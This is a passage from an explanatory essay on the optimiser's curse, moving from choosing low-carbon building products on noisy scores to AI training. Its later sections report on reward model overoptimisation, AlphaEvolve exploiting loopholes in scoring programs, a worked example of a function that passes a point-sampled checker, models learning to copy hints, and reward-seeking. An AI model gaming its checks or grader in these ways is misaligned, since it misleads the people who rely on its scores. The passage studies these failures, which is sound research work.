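Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, randomise the choice more carefully. Their method picks board i with a probability proportional to

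exp(−Sᵢ / (t × s))

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t sets the amount of randomness. At a small t, the lowest score nearly always wins. A board just behind the leader still has a known chance of winning, so there is no sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score to make the interval explode.

The new method was tested by selecting the best three options from simulated data. When the options were close and the data normally distributed, the older conditional intervals were about five and a half times as long as the new ones. Even when the options were well separated, the older intervals were about twice as long. Splitting the data produced intervals similar in length to the new ones but led to noticeably worse choices.

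The choice of insulation board would improve modestly. With two independent assessments of all fifty boards and the randomness Bakshi and colleagues used in their tests, the contractor would save roughly 50 kg, compared with 48 kg from choosing on one set of assessments and 55 kg from always taking the board with the lowest average.

A building design selects a winner in each product category. *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Microcredit and Economic Mobility* (Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh, 2024) extends the approach to several winners at once.

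No correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 participants. When the options were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. This method chooses a winner on one half of the data and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When one option was much better, the uncorrected estimate did best. Uncorrected estimates were also best for choosing between the options, because they use all the data to make the choice.

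### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

Some optimisers adjust a continuous setting instead of picking from a list. Suppose a contractor wants a standard order size for concrete pours. Ordering too much wastes concrete, and ordering too little means another delivery. In both cases, the extra emissions grow with the square of the mismatch. The contractor sets the order to the average amount needed in 20 recorded pours, and the extra emissions on those pours average 100 kg.

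Future pours will be worse on average, because the contractor fitted the order size to the 20 on record. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, estimate how much worse without any new data. Their criterion, OIC, is

average cost on the data − (1/n) × average of (gᵢ × dᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, the slope gᵢ is how fast the cost of record i changes as the setting rises, and the influence dᵢ is how much that record shifted the setting. A record usually shifts the setting in the direction that lowers its own cost, so the product gᵢdᵢ is usually negative and the correction raises the estimate.

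For the concrete order, gᵢ is 2 × (order − need) on pour i, and dᵢ is need − order. Their product averages −2 × 100 = −200, so the corrected figure is 100 + 200/20 = 110 kg. The exact answer, averaged over many sets of 20 pours, is 110.5 kg.

The usual alternative is cross-validation, which leaves out one group of records at a time, as in the Netflix tests. With five groups, it would give 111.8 kg on average, slightly too high because each fit uses only 16 of the 20 pours. Leaving out one pour at a time gives 110.8 kg but requires solving the optimisation problem 20 times. OIC solves it once, which matters when each solution takes hours.

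Iyengar and colleagues compared the methods on five ways of choosing an investment portfolio. OIC estimated the bias most accurately for three of them, and ten-fold cross-validation did so for the other two. In a separate test, they used each method to choose how tightly to restrict a portfolio. OIC found the best restriction in 65% of 200 trials. Ten-fold cross-validation found it in 63% but took about ten times as much computation. Choosing by the uncorrected figures gave the best restriction in only 6%.

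Correcting the bias can improve a choice when some options are more biased than others. For example, a looser restriction gives the optimiser more freedom to fit noise, so its uncorrected result is too optimistic by a larger margin.

OIC has stricter requirements than cross-validation. The records must be independent draws from the conditions in which the decision will apply. The analyst must know the cost function and how the data determine the setting, and the function must curve smoothly around its minimum. The influence estimates can be unreliable when a model has many parameters and few records.

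The list of fifty boards doesn't meet these conditions, because the contractor is choosing among separate products and has only one score for each. Iyengar and colleagues handle some choices of this kind by smoothing them into a weighted mix of options, but they still need repeated observations of the scores. OIC corrects for having too few records, so it can't detect an error that every record shares.

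### How held-out data wears out

A second set of scores stops being a fair test once it influences the choice. Suppose the contractor dislikes the winner's second score and orders one for the runner-up, then for the next board, until the ten boards with the best first scores all have a second score. The lowest of these second scores averages about 213 kg, but that board's true value averages about 250 kg. On average, the new choice is around 2 kg better than the original winner, but its reported score is 37 kg too low.

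The problem is worse when earlier scores determine what is scored next. Suppose a designer compares 100 pairs of equally good products on held-out scores and keeps the lower-scoring product from each pair. Each choice adds, on average, 0.56 standard deviations of favourable error, or 56 in total, while the ordinary error in the sum of 100 products is 10.

Giving the designer less information slows this exploitation of errors. Suppose the holder of the second set only says whether each design passes a carbon limit. Ten pass-or-fail answers have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so the designer can end up with at most 1,024 different designs. If the errors are normal, the final design's expected favourable error is at most √(2 ln 1,024) ≈ 3.7 standard deviations. If no more than one of the ten answers is a fail, there are only 11 possible sequences and this bound drops to 2.2 standard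 deviations.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst explores a training set freely and sends each question to the algorithm, which compares the answer from the training set with the answer from held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

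*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) shows that with this kind of noisy answering, the data needed grow with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions need about twice as much data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers another limited-feedback scheme, which is meant for confirming findings before publication and works for a wider range of hypotheses.

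Neither scheme would help much with a list of insulation boards. Their guarantees concern averages over many independent records, and noise large enough to hide a single board's second score would make the answer useless. An optimiser would also use up Thresholdout's budget quickly, because it keeps querying the winning boards, whose first and second scores disagree most.

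## Can the search itself be made harder to fool?

Correcting the scores of fifty equally well-documented insulation boards changes the predicted saving but not the choice of board. To cut emissions further, the contractor needs a rule that selects a different board when the lowest score is suspect. Ranking by posterior mean does this when some scores are less reliable than others, but it requires estimates of the category's average and of how much its products really differ. Several other rules need less information.

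### Penalising unspecific data

The EC3 database applies a penalty to a product's declared carbon when its EPD relies on unspecific data. Building Transparency illustrates the calculation with a copper data cable:

1. Model a typical product. The model cable causes 0.310 kg CO2e per metre, and its main inputs are copper, three plastics and electricity.
2. Find a typical and a high value for each uncertain input, where "high" means the 80th percentile of the market. Copper's carbon factor is typically 6.01 and its high value is 8.35.
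3. Raise one input at a time to its high value. The copper factor alone adds 13.7% to the cable's emissions.
4. Add up the increases within each group. The supply chain comes to 17.6%, variation between batches to 2.4% and the factory's electricity to 1.3%. Adding them assumes that if one supplier is worse than typical, all of them are.
5. Drop any group for which the EPD has specific data. Combine the rest, plus a 3% residual, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

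One real cable has an EPD with data from its own factory but not from its suppliers. The penalty therefore leaves out the 1.3% for the factory and is √(17.6² + 2.4² + 3²) = 18.0%, which raises the declared 0.349 kg per metre to 0.412 kg.

Building Transparency admits that the 3% is arbitrary. Its document also equates the 80th percentile with 1.282 standard deviations, which is the 90th percentile of a normal distribution. This error doesn't affect the 18.0%, but anyone who used 1.282 to convert the penalty into a standard deviation would get 14% instead of 21%.

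The penalty gives manufacturers a reason to disclose their own figures. Without it, cable makers whose copper has more embodied carbon than average would gain by using the average figure, but with the penalty only those in the highest-carbon fifth of the market do. A manufacturer that obtained specific figures for its whole supply chain would cut the penalty from 18.0% to 3.8%.

EC3's penalty is a weaker defence against the optimiser's curse, because it doesn't grow with the number of products a buyer compares. If the errors in the boards' scores have a standard deviation of 30 kg, an 80th-percentile penalty adds 25 kg, which matches the winner's average error on a list of five boards. On average, the winner's score is 48 kg too low on a list of fifty and 69 kg too low on a list of a thousand. The penalty is also a percentage, so it shrinks when a board's score is too low. A penalty of 8.4%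 adds 25 kg to a board that scores 300 kg but only 17 kg to one that scores 205 kg.

A penalty can still improve the choice when some data are better than others. Here are the precise and vague boards from the shrinkage example, plus a third with a very low score:

| Board | Score (kg) | Standard deviation of error (kg) | Score plus penalty (kg) | Expected true value (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise EPD | 225 | 10 | 233 | 233 |
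| Vague EPD | 210 | 40 | 244 | 268 |
| Vague EPD, very low score | 150 | 40 | 184 | 246 |

The penalty correctly ranks the precise board ahead of the vague one that scores 210 kg. It doesn't do so for the vague one that scores 150 kg, because the penalty stays at 34 kg however implausible the score is. A longer list will contain more scores like that.

### Comparing uncertain products by simulation

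Life-cycle analysts have their own rules for deciding whether one product has a lower environmental impact than another when the estimates are uncertain. They usually start with a Monte Carlo simulation of both. Within each run, they can use the same random value for anything the products share, such as electricity from the same grid.

Mendoza Beltran, Prado and colleagues (2018), in *Quantified Uncertainties in Comparative Life Cycle Assessment*, tried five such rules on three cars: one with a combustion engine, one with a battery and one with a hydrogen fuel cell. They simulated each car 1,000 times and compared ten environmental impacts. The rules disagreed about whether the combustion and battery cars differ in acidification:

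| Rule | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discernibility | How often does each car do better? | 45% and 54% of runs |
| Impact relevance | How big is the gap relative to the spread? | 0.24, where the clearest gap scored 6.68 |
| Overlap | How much do the two distributions overlap? | 88% |
| Significance test | Do the averages differ? | Yes |
| Modified significance test | Do they differ by at least 0.2 standard deviations? | No |

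Every pair of cars differed significantly on every impact under the ordinary significance test, because almost any difference becomes significant with enough runs and the analyst decides how many runs to do.

Overlap can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a consistent difference. For ionising radiation, the distributions for the combustion and hydrogen cars overlapped by 79%, but the hydrogen car did better in all 1,000 runs. Most of the uncertainty was common to both cars and cancelled within each run. Mendoza Beltran and colleagues therefore recommend the modified test for confirming a claim and discernibility for exploring the results.

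None of the five rules accounts for the winner having been picked from a long list. The researchers tried a stricter significance level to correct for making 30 comparisons (ten impacts for each of three pairs), and no conclusion changed. But that adjustment only guards against chance differences between simulation runs. It doesn't remove the favourable error in a winning score, because every run repeats that error.

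Suppose the contractor compares the winning board, which scores 205 kg, with a standard board known to emit 240 kg. A simulation with the correct error of 30 kg puts the winner ahead in 88% of runs. But if we also account for the boards' true emissions, which average 300 kg with a spread of 30 kg, the chance that the winner really emits less than the standard board is only 28%.

Requiring a minimum margin doesn't fix this. If the contractor counts only differences of at least a factor of 1.2, the winner appears to beat the standard board in 43% of runs and to lose to it in 0.3%. The real probabilities of beating it and losing to it by that margin are about 1% and 5%.

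These rules also depend on the analyst having an accurate estimate of the uncertainty. Mendoza Beltran and colleagues assume the estimate is adequate, and warn that any test is only as good as its input data.

### Choosing for the worst plausible case

Robust optimisation picks the option with the lowest emissions under the worst plausible data. The analyst sets a range for each uncertain figure and finds the highest emissions each option could have within those ranges. With ranges of two standard deviations, the board with vague data that scores 210 kg could emit up to 290 kg, and the one with precise data that scores 225 kg could emit up to 245 kg, so the analyst picks the one with precise data.

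Assuming the worst for every product at once is less pessimistic than it sounds when a designer has picked them all for their low scores. In the earlier building with twenty categories, the chosen products score 4,092 kg in total. Adding the worst-case error of 60 kg to each gives 5,292 kg, only about 5% above the expected true total of 5,046 kg. The true total would exceed 5,292 kg about 1% of the time.

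Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to a probability distribution. Suppose a contractor has records of the emissions from N past deliveries by each of two concrete suppliers. For each supplier, the method considers every distribution close enough to the records and finds the highest average emissions among them. It then picks the supplier whose worst-case average is lower. When the set of distributions is small, the worst-case average is roughly the recorded average plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

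If the first supplier's deliveries average 100 kg with a standard deviation of 40 kg, the second's average 105 kg with a standard deviation of 10 kg, and the multiple is 0.3, the worst averages are 112 kg for the first supplier and 108 kg for the second, so the contractor picks the second.

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove a guarantee that covers every possible decision at once, so it still holds after an optimiser has chosen one. The chance that even one decision has a true average loss above its predicted worst-case average falls roughly as e^(−rN), where N is the number of records and the analyst sets r by choosing how large a set of distributions to consider. Doubling the number of records roughly squares this chance, for example from 1% to 0.01%.

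The result depends on how the method measures distance between distributions. Liu and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail for outcomes that vary continuously if the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Their smoothed version of the divergence, which also allows the recorded values to shift slightly, restores the guarantee. The predictions made with it are close to the least pessimistic that any method could make with the same guarantee.

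The guarantee holds only if the records are independent draws from the distribution that will apply to the decision, so it doesn't cover a list of EPDs with one figure per product.

A guarantee that covers every option can also be too weak to use. For the errors of all fifty boards to stay within the margin 95% of the time, each board needs a margin of 92 kg. The margin grows with the list, from 77 kg for ten boards to 117 kg for a thousand. With fifty boards, the contractor could promise only that the winner emits no more than 297 kg, when the average board emits 300 kg.

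### Aiming at a percentile

Designers can compromise between the average and the worst case by using a high percentile. *CarbonClarity* estimates that chips made with 7-nanometre technology cause 2.52 kg CO2e per square centimetre on average, with a 95th percentile of 4.13 kg. It uses such estimates to choose between four sizes of an AI accelerator under a carbon budget. A designer who relied on the average would choose the largest and risk a 21.2% overrun, while one who assumed the worst case would choose the second smallest. A designer who used the 95th percentile would choose the size in between, which performs 34% better than the worst-case choice and has less than a 5% chance of exceeding the budget.

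This works because the four sizes share the same factory data, so choosing among them adds little selection bias. For fifty boards with independent errors, the 95th percentile of the winner's stated range is 254 kg, but the true value exceeds this about 47% of the time instead of 5%.

Some choices need little protection from data errors because a moderate mistake adds little to total emissions. Thicker insulation causes more emissions in manufacture but saves more in heating, so the best thickness depends on uncertain data and on the analyst's assumptions. *Approach to manage parameter and choice uncertainty in life cycle optimisation* (Ylmén, Mjörnell and colleagues, 2021) offers a procedure for handling both when choosing the thickness.

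Suppose, as a simplification, that manufacturing emissions are proportional to the insulation's thickness and heating emissions are inversely proportional to it. If the insulation's carbon factor is 20% too low, the optimiser makes the insulation 12% too thick. The design's total emissions are only 0.6% above the minimum, although the reported total is 11% too low.

### Preferring gains that a test can confirm

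Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, took the eventual test into account when choosing a policy. They used a trial that randomly assigned about 680,000 patients of an American pharmacy chain to one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or to a control group. They trained a model on 70% of the usable patients and kept the rest for testing.

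The model predicted that sending each patient the best message for them would raise vaccinations by 20%. The test estimated a rise of 3.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. This was partly because the test could use only the roughly one in 23 patients who happened to have received the message the model predicted would be best for them.

Their alternative balances two goals when choosing a policy: a large expected gain, and a large expected gain relative to its standard error in the test. The policy can assign different probabilities to several messages instead of always sending a patient the same one. Where outcomes are noisy, it stays closer to the original random assignment, so more of the test data count towards its evaluation.

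One such policy achieved a similar gain of 3.5%, this time significant at the 95% level. A more cautious policy's gain was significant at the 99% level but only half as large. The model still greatly overestimated the gains from all of these policies, so Bastani and colleagues needed the separate test data to measure the actual gains.

Nobody can run this kind of test on a building's carbon, but a design team can give some preference to savings it can check later, such as using less concrete, over savings that depend on an unusually low carbon factor.

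### Accepting the first good score

A contractor who sets a limit and buys the first board that meets it, instead of looking for the lowest score, is still subject to the curse. A limit also selects for favourable error, as the earlier carbon target did, even if the buyer never compares one option with another. Marks (2013) named this effect in *The Satisficer's Curse*.

For the insulation boards, the effect depends on how strict the limit is:

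| Accept the first board that scores below (kg) | Boards examined, on average | Average score (kg) | Average true value (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 266 | 283 |
| 258 | 6 | 235 | 268 |
| 215 | 44 | 199 | 250 |

In every row, half of the apparent saving is error, as it is for the lowest of fifty scores. A lenient limit reduces the error in kilograms only because it also reduces the saving.

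A limit on searching can still be sensible because searching takes time. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Burgess, 2025) models someone with limited time who must decide at each step whether to keep searching. The best threshold for stopping is above the average reward but finite, and it rises when there is more time to search. Being too ambitious is worse on average than being too cautious. However, stopping the search does not correct the score of the board the contractor stops at.

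Requiring a board to meet the limit under several databases doesn't avoid the problem either. The number of databases it passes under becomes the new score. If the board's EPD leaves out an ingredient, the board may pass under all of them.

### Checking only the leaders

A second assessment of all fifty boards would raise the real saving from 48 kg to 55 kg, but most of the extra work would go on boards that have almost no chance of winning. The contractor could instead reassess only the boards with the lowest first scores, then pick the one with the lowest average of its two scores. If the errors in the two assessments are independent, the approximate results are:

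| Boards reassessed | Total assessments | Real saving (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 48 |
| Best two | 52 | 52 |
| Best five | 55 | 54 |
| All fifty | 100 | 55 |

Five extra assessments therefore bring most of the benefit of fifty, though the winner's average score still needs correcting.

Checking the leaders works particularly well for catching gross errors that make a score too low, because those errors push a board to the top of the list. In the earlier example with 500 boards, where 1% had scores ten times too low, about five boards would have this error, and all of them would be among the first the contractor checked. If the first few boards all fail, the contractor should continue down the list.

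An assessor can also choose which data to check within a single product. For the data cable, copper's carbon factor accounts for 13.7 of the 17.6 percentage points of supply-chain uncertainty. A specific figure for the copper alone would cut the cable's total penalty from 18.0% to 5.5%, while specific figures for all three plastics would cut it only to 14.2%. In *CarbonClarity*'s analysis of a server processor, the energy that factories use per unit of chip area is the largest source of uncertainty and process gases are the smallest, so it would be better to check energy use first.

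The check is most useful when its result could change which board the contractor buys. Another assessment might do that if two boards are nearly level or the leading board's data are vague. It is unlikely to if the leading board is 60 kg ahead and both it and its closest rival have precise data.

### What caution costs

The simplest cautious rule is to ignore every product with poor data. Suppose 25 of the fifty boards have precise EPDs, with errors of 10 kg, and 25 have vague ones, with errors of 40 kg. If both groups have the same true emissions on average, buying the board with the lowest score saves about 41 kg. Ignoring the vague group and buying the lowest-scoring board from the rest saves 56 kg. Ranking all fifty by posterior mean saves 57 kg, so the cautious rule falls less than 1 kg short of the best possible choice.

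The harm is much greater if the poorly documented products are really better. Suppose the boards with vague data are made of a new material that averages 250 kg, and the boards with precise data still average 300 kg. A buyer who knew this could choose a new board with expected emissions of about 215 kg. A buyer who insisted on precise data would end up with a board that emits about 244 kg, and the manufacturer of the new material would lose the sale. This harm comes from banning the poorly documented boards outright. With a moderate penalty, the buyer would often still have chosen the new material.

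Worst-case reasoning can rule out any change. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, gives an invented example of a shop that has tried two ranges of products, the better of which earns $21 per customer. Many models of what customers want fit the sales data, and no new range beats $21 under all of them, so an owner who planned for the worst would never change the range.

Sturt's solution uses the owner's belief that the shop's manager knows the customers. If the manager does, the best past range probably earned close to the best possible revenue, and the owner can discard models that imply a large gap. If its revenue was within 30% of the best possible, one new range is guaranteed to earn at least 5.2% more than the old one. If it was within 12%, the guarantee rises to 13.7%. If the belief is wrong, the new range loses at most 2.4%. Sturt calculates the guarantee for every possible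 gap, so the owner can make the judgement without settling on a precise figure.

Caution can also be right for each firm and still slow an industry down. Rasmusen shows that the more successful a firm is, the better an innovation should look before the firm adopts it. Other things being equal, successful firms therefore spend less on research, adopt fewer innovations and are less likely to advance their industry's best practice. A contractor with a good standard design has sound reasons to wait for better data on a new low-carbon material, but if every such contractor waits, the material's manufacturer may never sell enough to pay for those data.

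## Do AI systems optimised on imperfect scores meet the same problem?

Like a designer who wants a low-carbon building, developers who want a chatbot to give good answers can't directly measure what they want at the scale they need. People can judge answers, but too slowly and expensively to judge the huge number that a system produces in training. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second AI system that takes a question and an answer and outputs a score, which is supposed to be higher for better answers.

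Reward models usually learn from comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and say which they prefer, and training adjusts the model until its scores predict their choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that someone prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

An answer wins half the time against one with an equal score, 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 95% of the time when it leads by three.

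Like a carbon figure, the reward model's output is a score S = T + e, where T is how good the answer really is and e is the error. Unlike with carbon, a higher score is better, so a favourable error is positive. For mathematics and programming, a program can produce the score instead, for example by testing whether the submitted code works.

### Keeping the best of n answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. As *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it, a language model generates n independent answers to a question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Generating more answers raises the expected score, with diminishing returns, and takes more computing time.

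Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest raises the same problem as choosing an insulation board by its reported embodied carbon. If true quality and the reward model's errors are normally distributed and vary equally, on average half of the top-scoring answer's apparent improvement over the average answer is error, whether it is the best of 50 answers or of 1,000.

As with carbon scores, an error that affects every answer equally doesn't change which one scores highest, and scoring an answer again with the same reward model can't reveal a mistake in the first score.

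AI developers can test what happens when a search gets very long because they can generate as many answers as their budget allows, whereas a contractor has to choose from the boards that manufacturers sell.

### The true reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, ran this test on GPT-3-era models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. So that they could know the true value of every answer, they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and defined its score as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used 90,000 of those labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

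The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then levelled off and fell even as the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the selected answers' distribution had moved from the original one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the curve that fitted the gold score was

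R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers generated (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

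Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The optimiser's curse explains only part of the curve. For normal errors, the expected gap for n equal options is between 1.28 and 1.36 times d for every n in the earlier table, from two options to a million. Random error should therefore make the gap between the proxy and gold scores widen roughly linearly with d, while the gold score keeps rising more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues derive the same reliability ratio as the earlier sections and note that if independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose.

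The βd term must have another cause. The errors could have heavy tails, but Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal. The reward model learned from ordinary answers, and a long search finds unusual ones. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that more length is always better, and the search will then find answers that are far too long. OpenAI had seen optimised systems do this in other experiments. The straight-line model failed in the same way, because it was accurate for 99% of its range but led the decision maker to a choice in the other 1%.

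Larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and β shrank smoothly as the models grew. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

The size of the system that wrote the answers mattered less. A system with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both systems, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same d.

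Gao and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time along the curve d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than the other method did for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

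The gold model makes these curves possible, but it is also the main reason to be cautious about them. It stands in for human judges, so the experiments leave out any difference between what judges prefer and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on that feedback would have scored the pretence as a success.

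### Newer measurements

Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods are still subject to overoptimisation. It used GPT-4's preferences as the stand-in for truth. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, so there is little reason to rely on the exact formula.

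*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-n test, where each model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 questions. All three gave their picks higher scores as the number of answers grew. The conventional reward model gave its picks the highest scores of the three, but a separate gold model scored those picks lowest. This resembles the case of the two carbon consultants, in which the one with poorer data delivered a smaller saving than the other despite reporting a larger one.

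The largest of the recent experiments tested how much it would help to use more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192.

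That peak rose roughly in a straight line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, which is too close to tell which form is better for that proxy. For the larger proxies with accurate labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better.

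Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that is nearly the fifty-board example. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has to choose one using comparisons. They prove that the expected gain over a random answer can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

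The M part of the limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. Even a perfect learner could do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The K part limits the search itself. For the best of 1,000 answers, K is 5.9 and the limit is 3.44σ, while the exact value for someone who could see the true rewards is 3.24σ.

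The limit levels off once there are no more comparisons to use, but it never falls. The proof that developers can get close to it uses the expected true reward given all the comparisons as the proxy. This is the posterior mean, the fully corrected score from the section on shrinkage. If developers choose the option with the highest posterior mean, searching longer doesn't make the choice worse. A trained reward model only approximates the posterior mean, so optimising against it can still lower the true reward, as Gao and colleagues observed.

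Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels by drawing each preference at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same curve still explained about 95% of the variation, so random disagreement between judges seems less damaging than one might expect. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human judges, whose mistakes may follow a pattern.

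### Publishing the best of many models

Companies also select among whole AI systems. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of companies knew they could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one with the highest score. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of votes against its rival.

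Some of the 50 points could be a real improvement. The best of 20 normal scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of about 27 points between versions would be enough to produce the increase. All 50 points are error if the versions are equally good, but if half the variance in their scores reflects real differences, 25 of the points are real.

The ranking is unfair in either case when some companies don't know about private testing. If a rival has an equally good range of models but submits one without private testing, it will appear 50 points worse on average. Visitors to the leaderboard can't correct for this, because they don't see the versions that the first company withdrew. A manufacturer that commissions several carbon assessments and publishes only the lowest creates the same problem.

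### Loopholes in a checker

The errors in a vote or a reward model are partly random. A program that checks a mathematical construction makes no random errors, but a search can still exploit it if the check is incomplete.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical constructions by having language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeping the versions that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions. Some scoring programs checked only separate points when a condition, such as a function being positive, should hold everywhere. Others relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

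A made-up example shows how bad a gap between test points can be. Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The correct answer is zero. If the checker tests only the points 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, then

f(x) = −c × sin²(100πx)

passes, because it equals zero at every one of those points. Between them it is negative, and its average is −c/2. A search can make the score as good as it likes by increasing c.

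Very few random functions would have this flaw, so a test on random functions would make the checker look excellent. The search finds the flaw because moving towards functions that have it improves the score.

A correct checker has no error to exploit, so a longer search can only help. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) illustrates AlphaEvolve with a geometry problem in which a program proposes the centres of circles, and a checker rejects invalid output and calculates the radius. The program can use any method, since only the radius counts. The mathematician's work then includes designing checkers whose scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" and proving any general result the constructions suggest.

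Mathematics has this advantage over embodied carbon assessment. A mathematician who suspects the function above can test it at x = 0.005 and see that it is negative, but nobody can run an equivalent test on an insulation board's supply chain.

### When the optimiser changes the options

A buyer sorting fifty insulation boards does not change them. The errors are already in the boards' records, and the search can only choose among those records. Best-of-n sampling is similar, because every answer comes from the unchanged language model. To find a kind of answer that the model writes once in a trillion attempts, a developer would need about a trillion attempts.

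Reinforcement learning can gradually lead a model to give answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. Each round makes some kinds of answer more common, and the next round starts from the changed model, so an answer that was almost impossible at the start can become routine.

An equation from evolutionary biology describes one round. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, consider any measurable trait of an answer, such as its length or whether it flatters the user. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and w the answer's probability after the round divided by its probability before. The trait's new average is E[w × s], and w averages 1, so the change in the average is

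E[w × s] − E[w] × E[s] = Cov(w, s)

Suppose half of all answers flatter the user, and a round of training multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.1 and of each other answer by 0.9. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%, whether the reward model rewards flattery itself or flattering answers happen to be better in some other way.

The error in the score is also a trait in this sense. If w rises in proportion to S, and true quality and error are independent, one round raises average true quality in proportion to τ² and average error in proportion to σ². The share of the improvement that is real is again the reliability ratio. A single small training step therefore behaves like choosing from a list. Many steps may not, because each round changes the answers, which can change how quality and error are related.

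Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four possible answers. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

After 100 rounds, the models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, and one that copies these hints is right at least 50% of the time, so copying earns a model that is bad at arithmetic a higher reward. The score measured what the researchers asked for and contained no errors on the training questions. But it didn't distinguish between doing the sum and copying the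 hint, which gives the wrong answer whenever the hint is wrong.

The covariance formula tracked this change closely from one round to the next. But it needs the model from both before and after each round, so it can't by itself forecast a whole run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts to forecast how a behaviour will spread, using how common it is before reinforcement learning and how far above average the answers containing it score. This predicted the outcome better than the starting frequency alone. Some behaviours became much more or less common during training.

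### Learning to please the grader

Copying a hint raises a model's score only on questions that come with hints. A model could learn a more general habit of working out what its grader (whatever produces the score) rewards and then providing it. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

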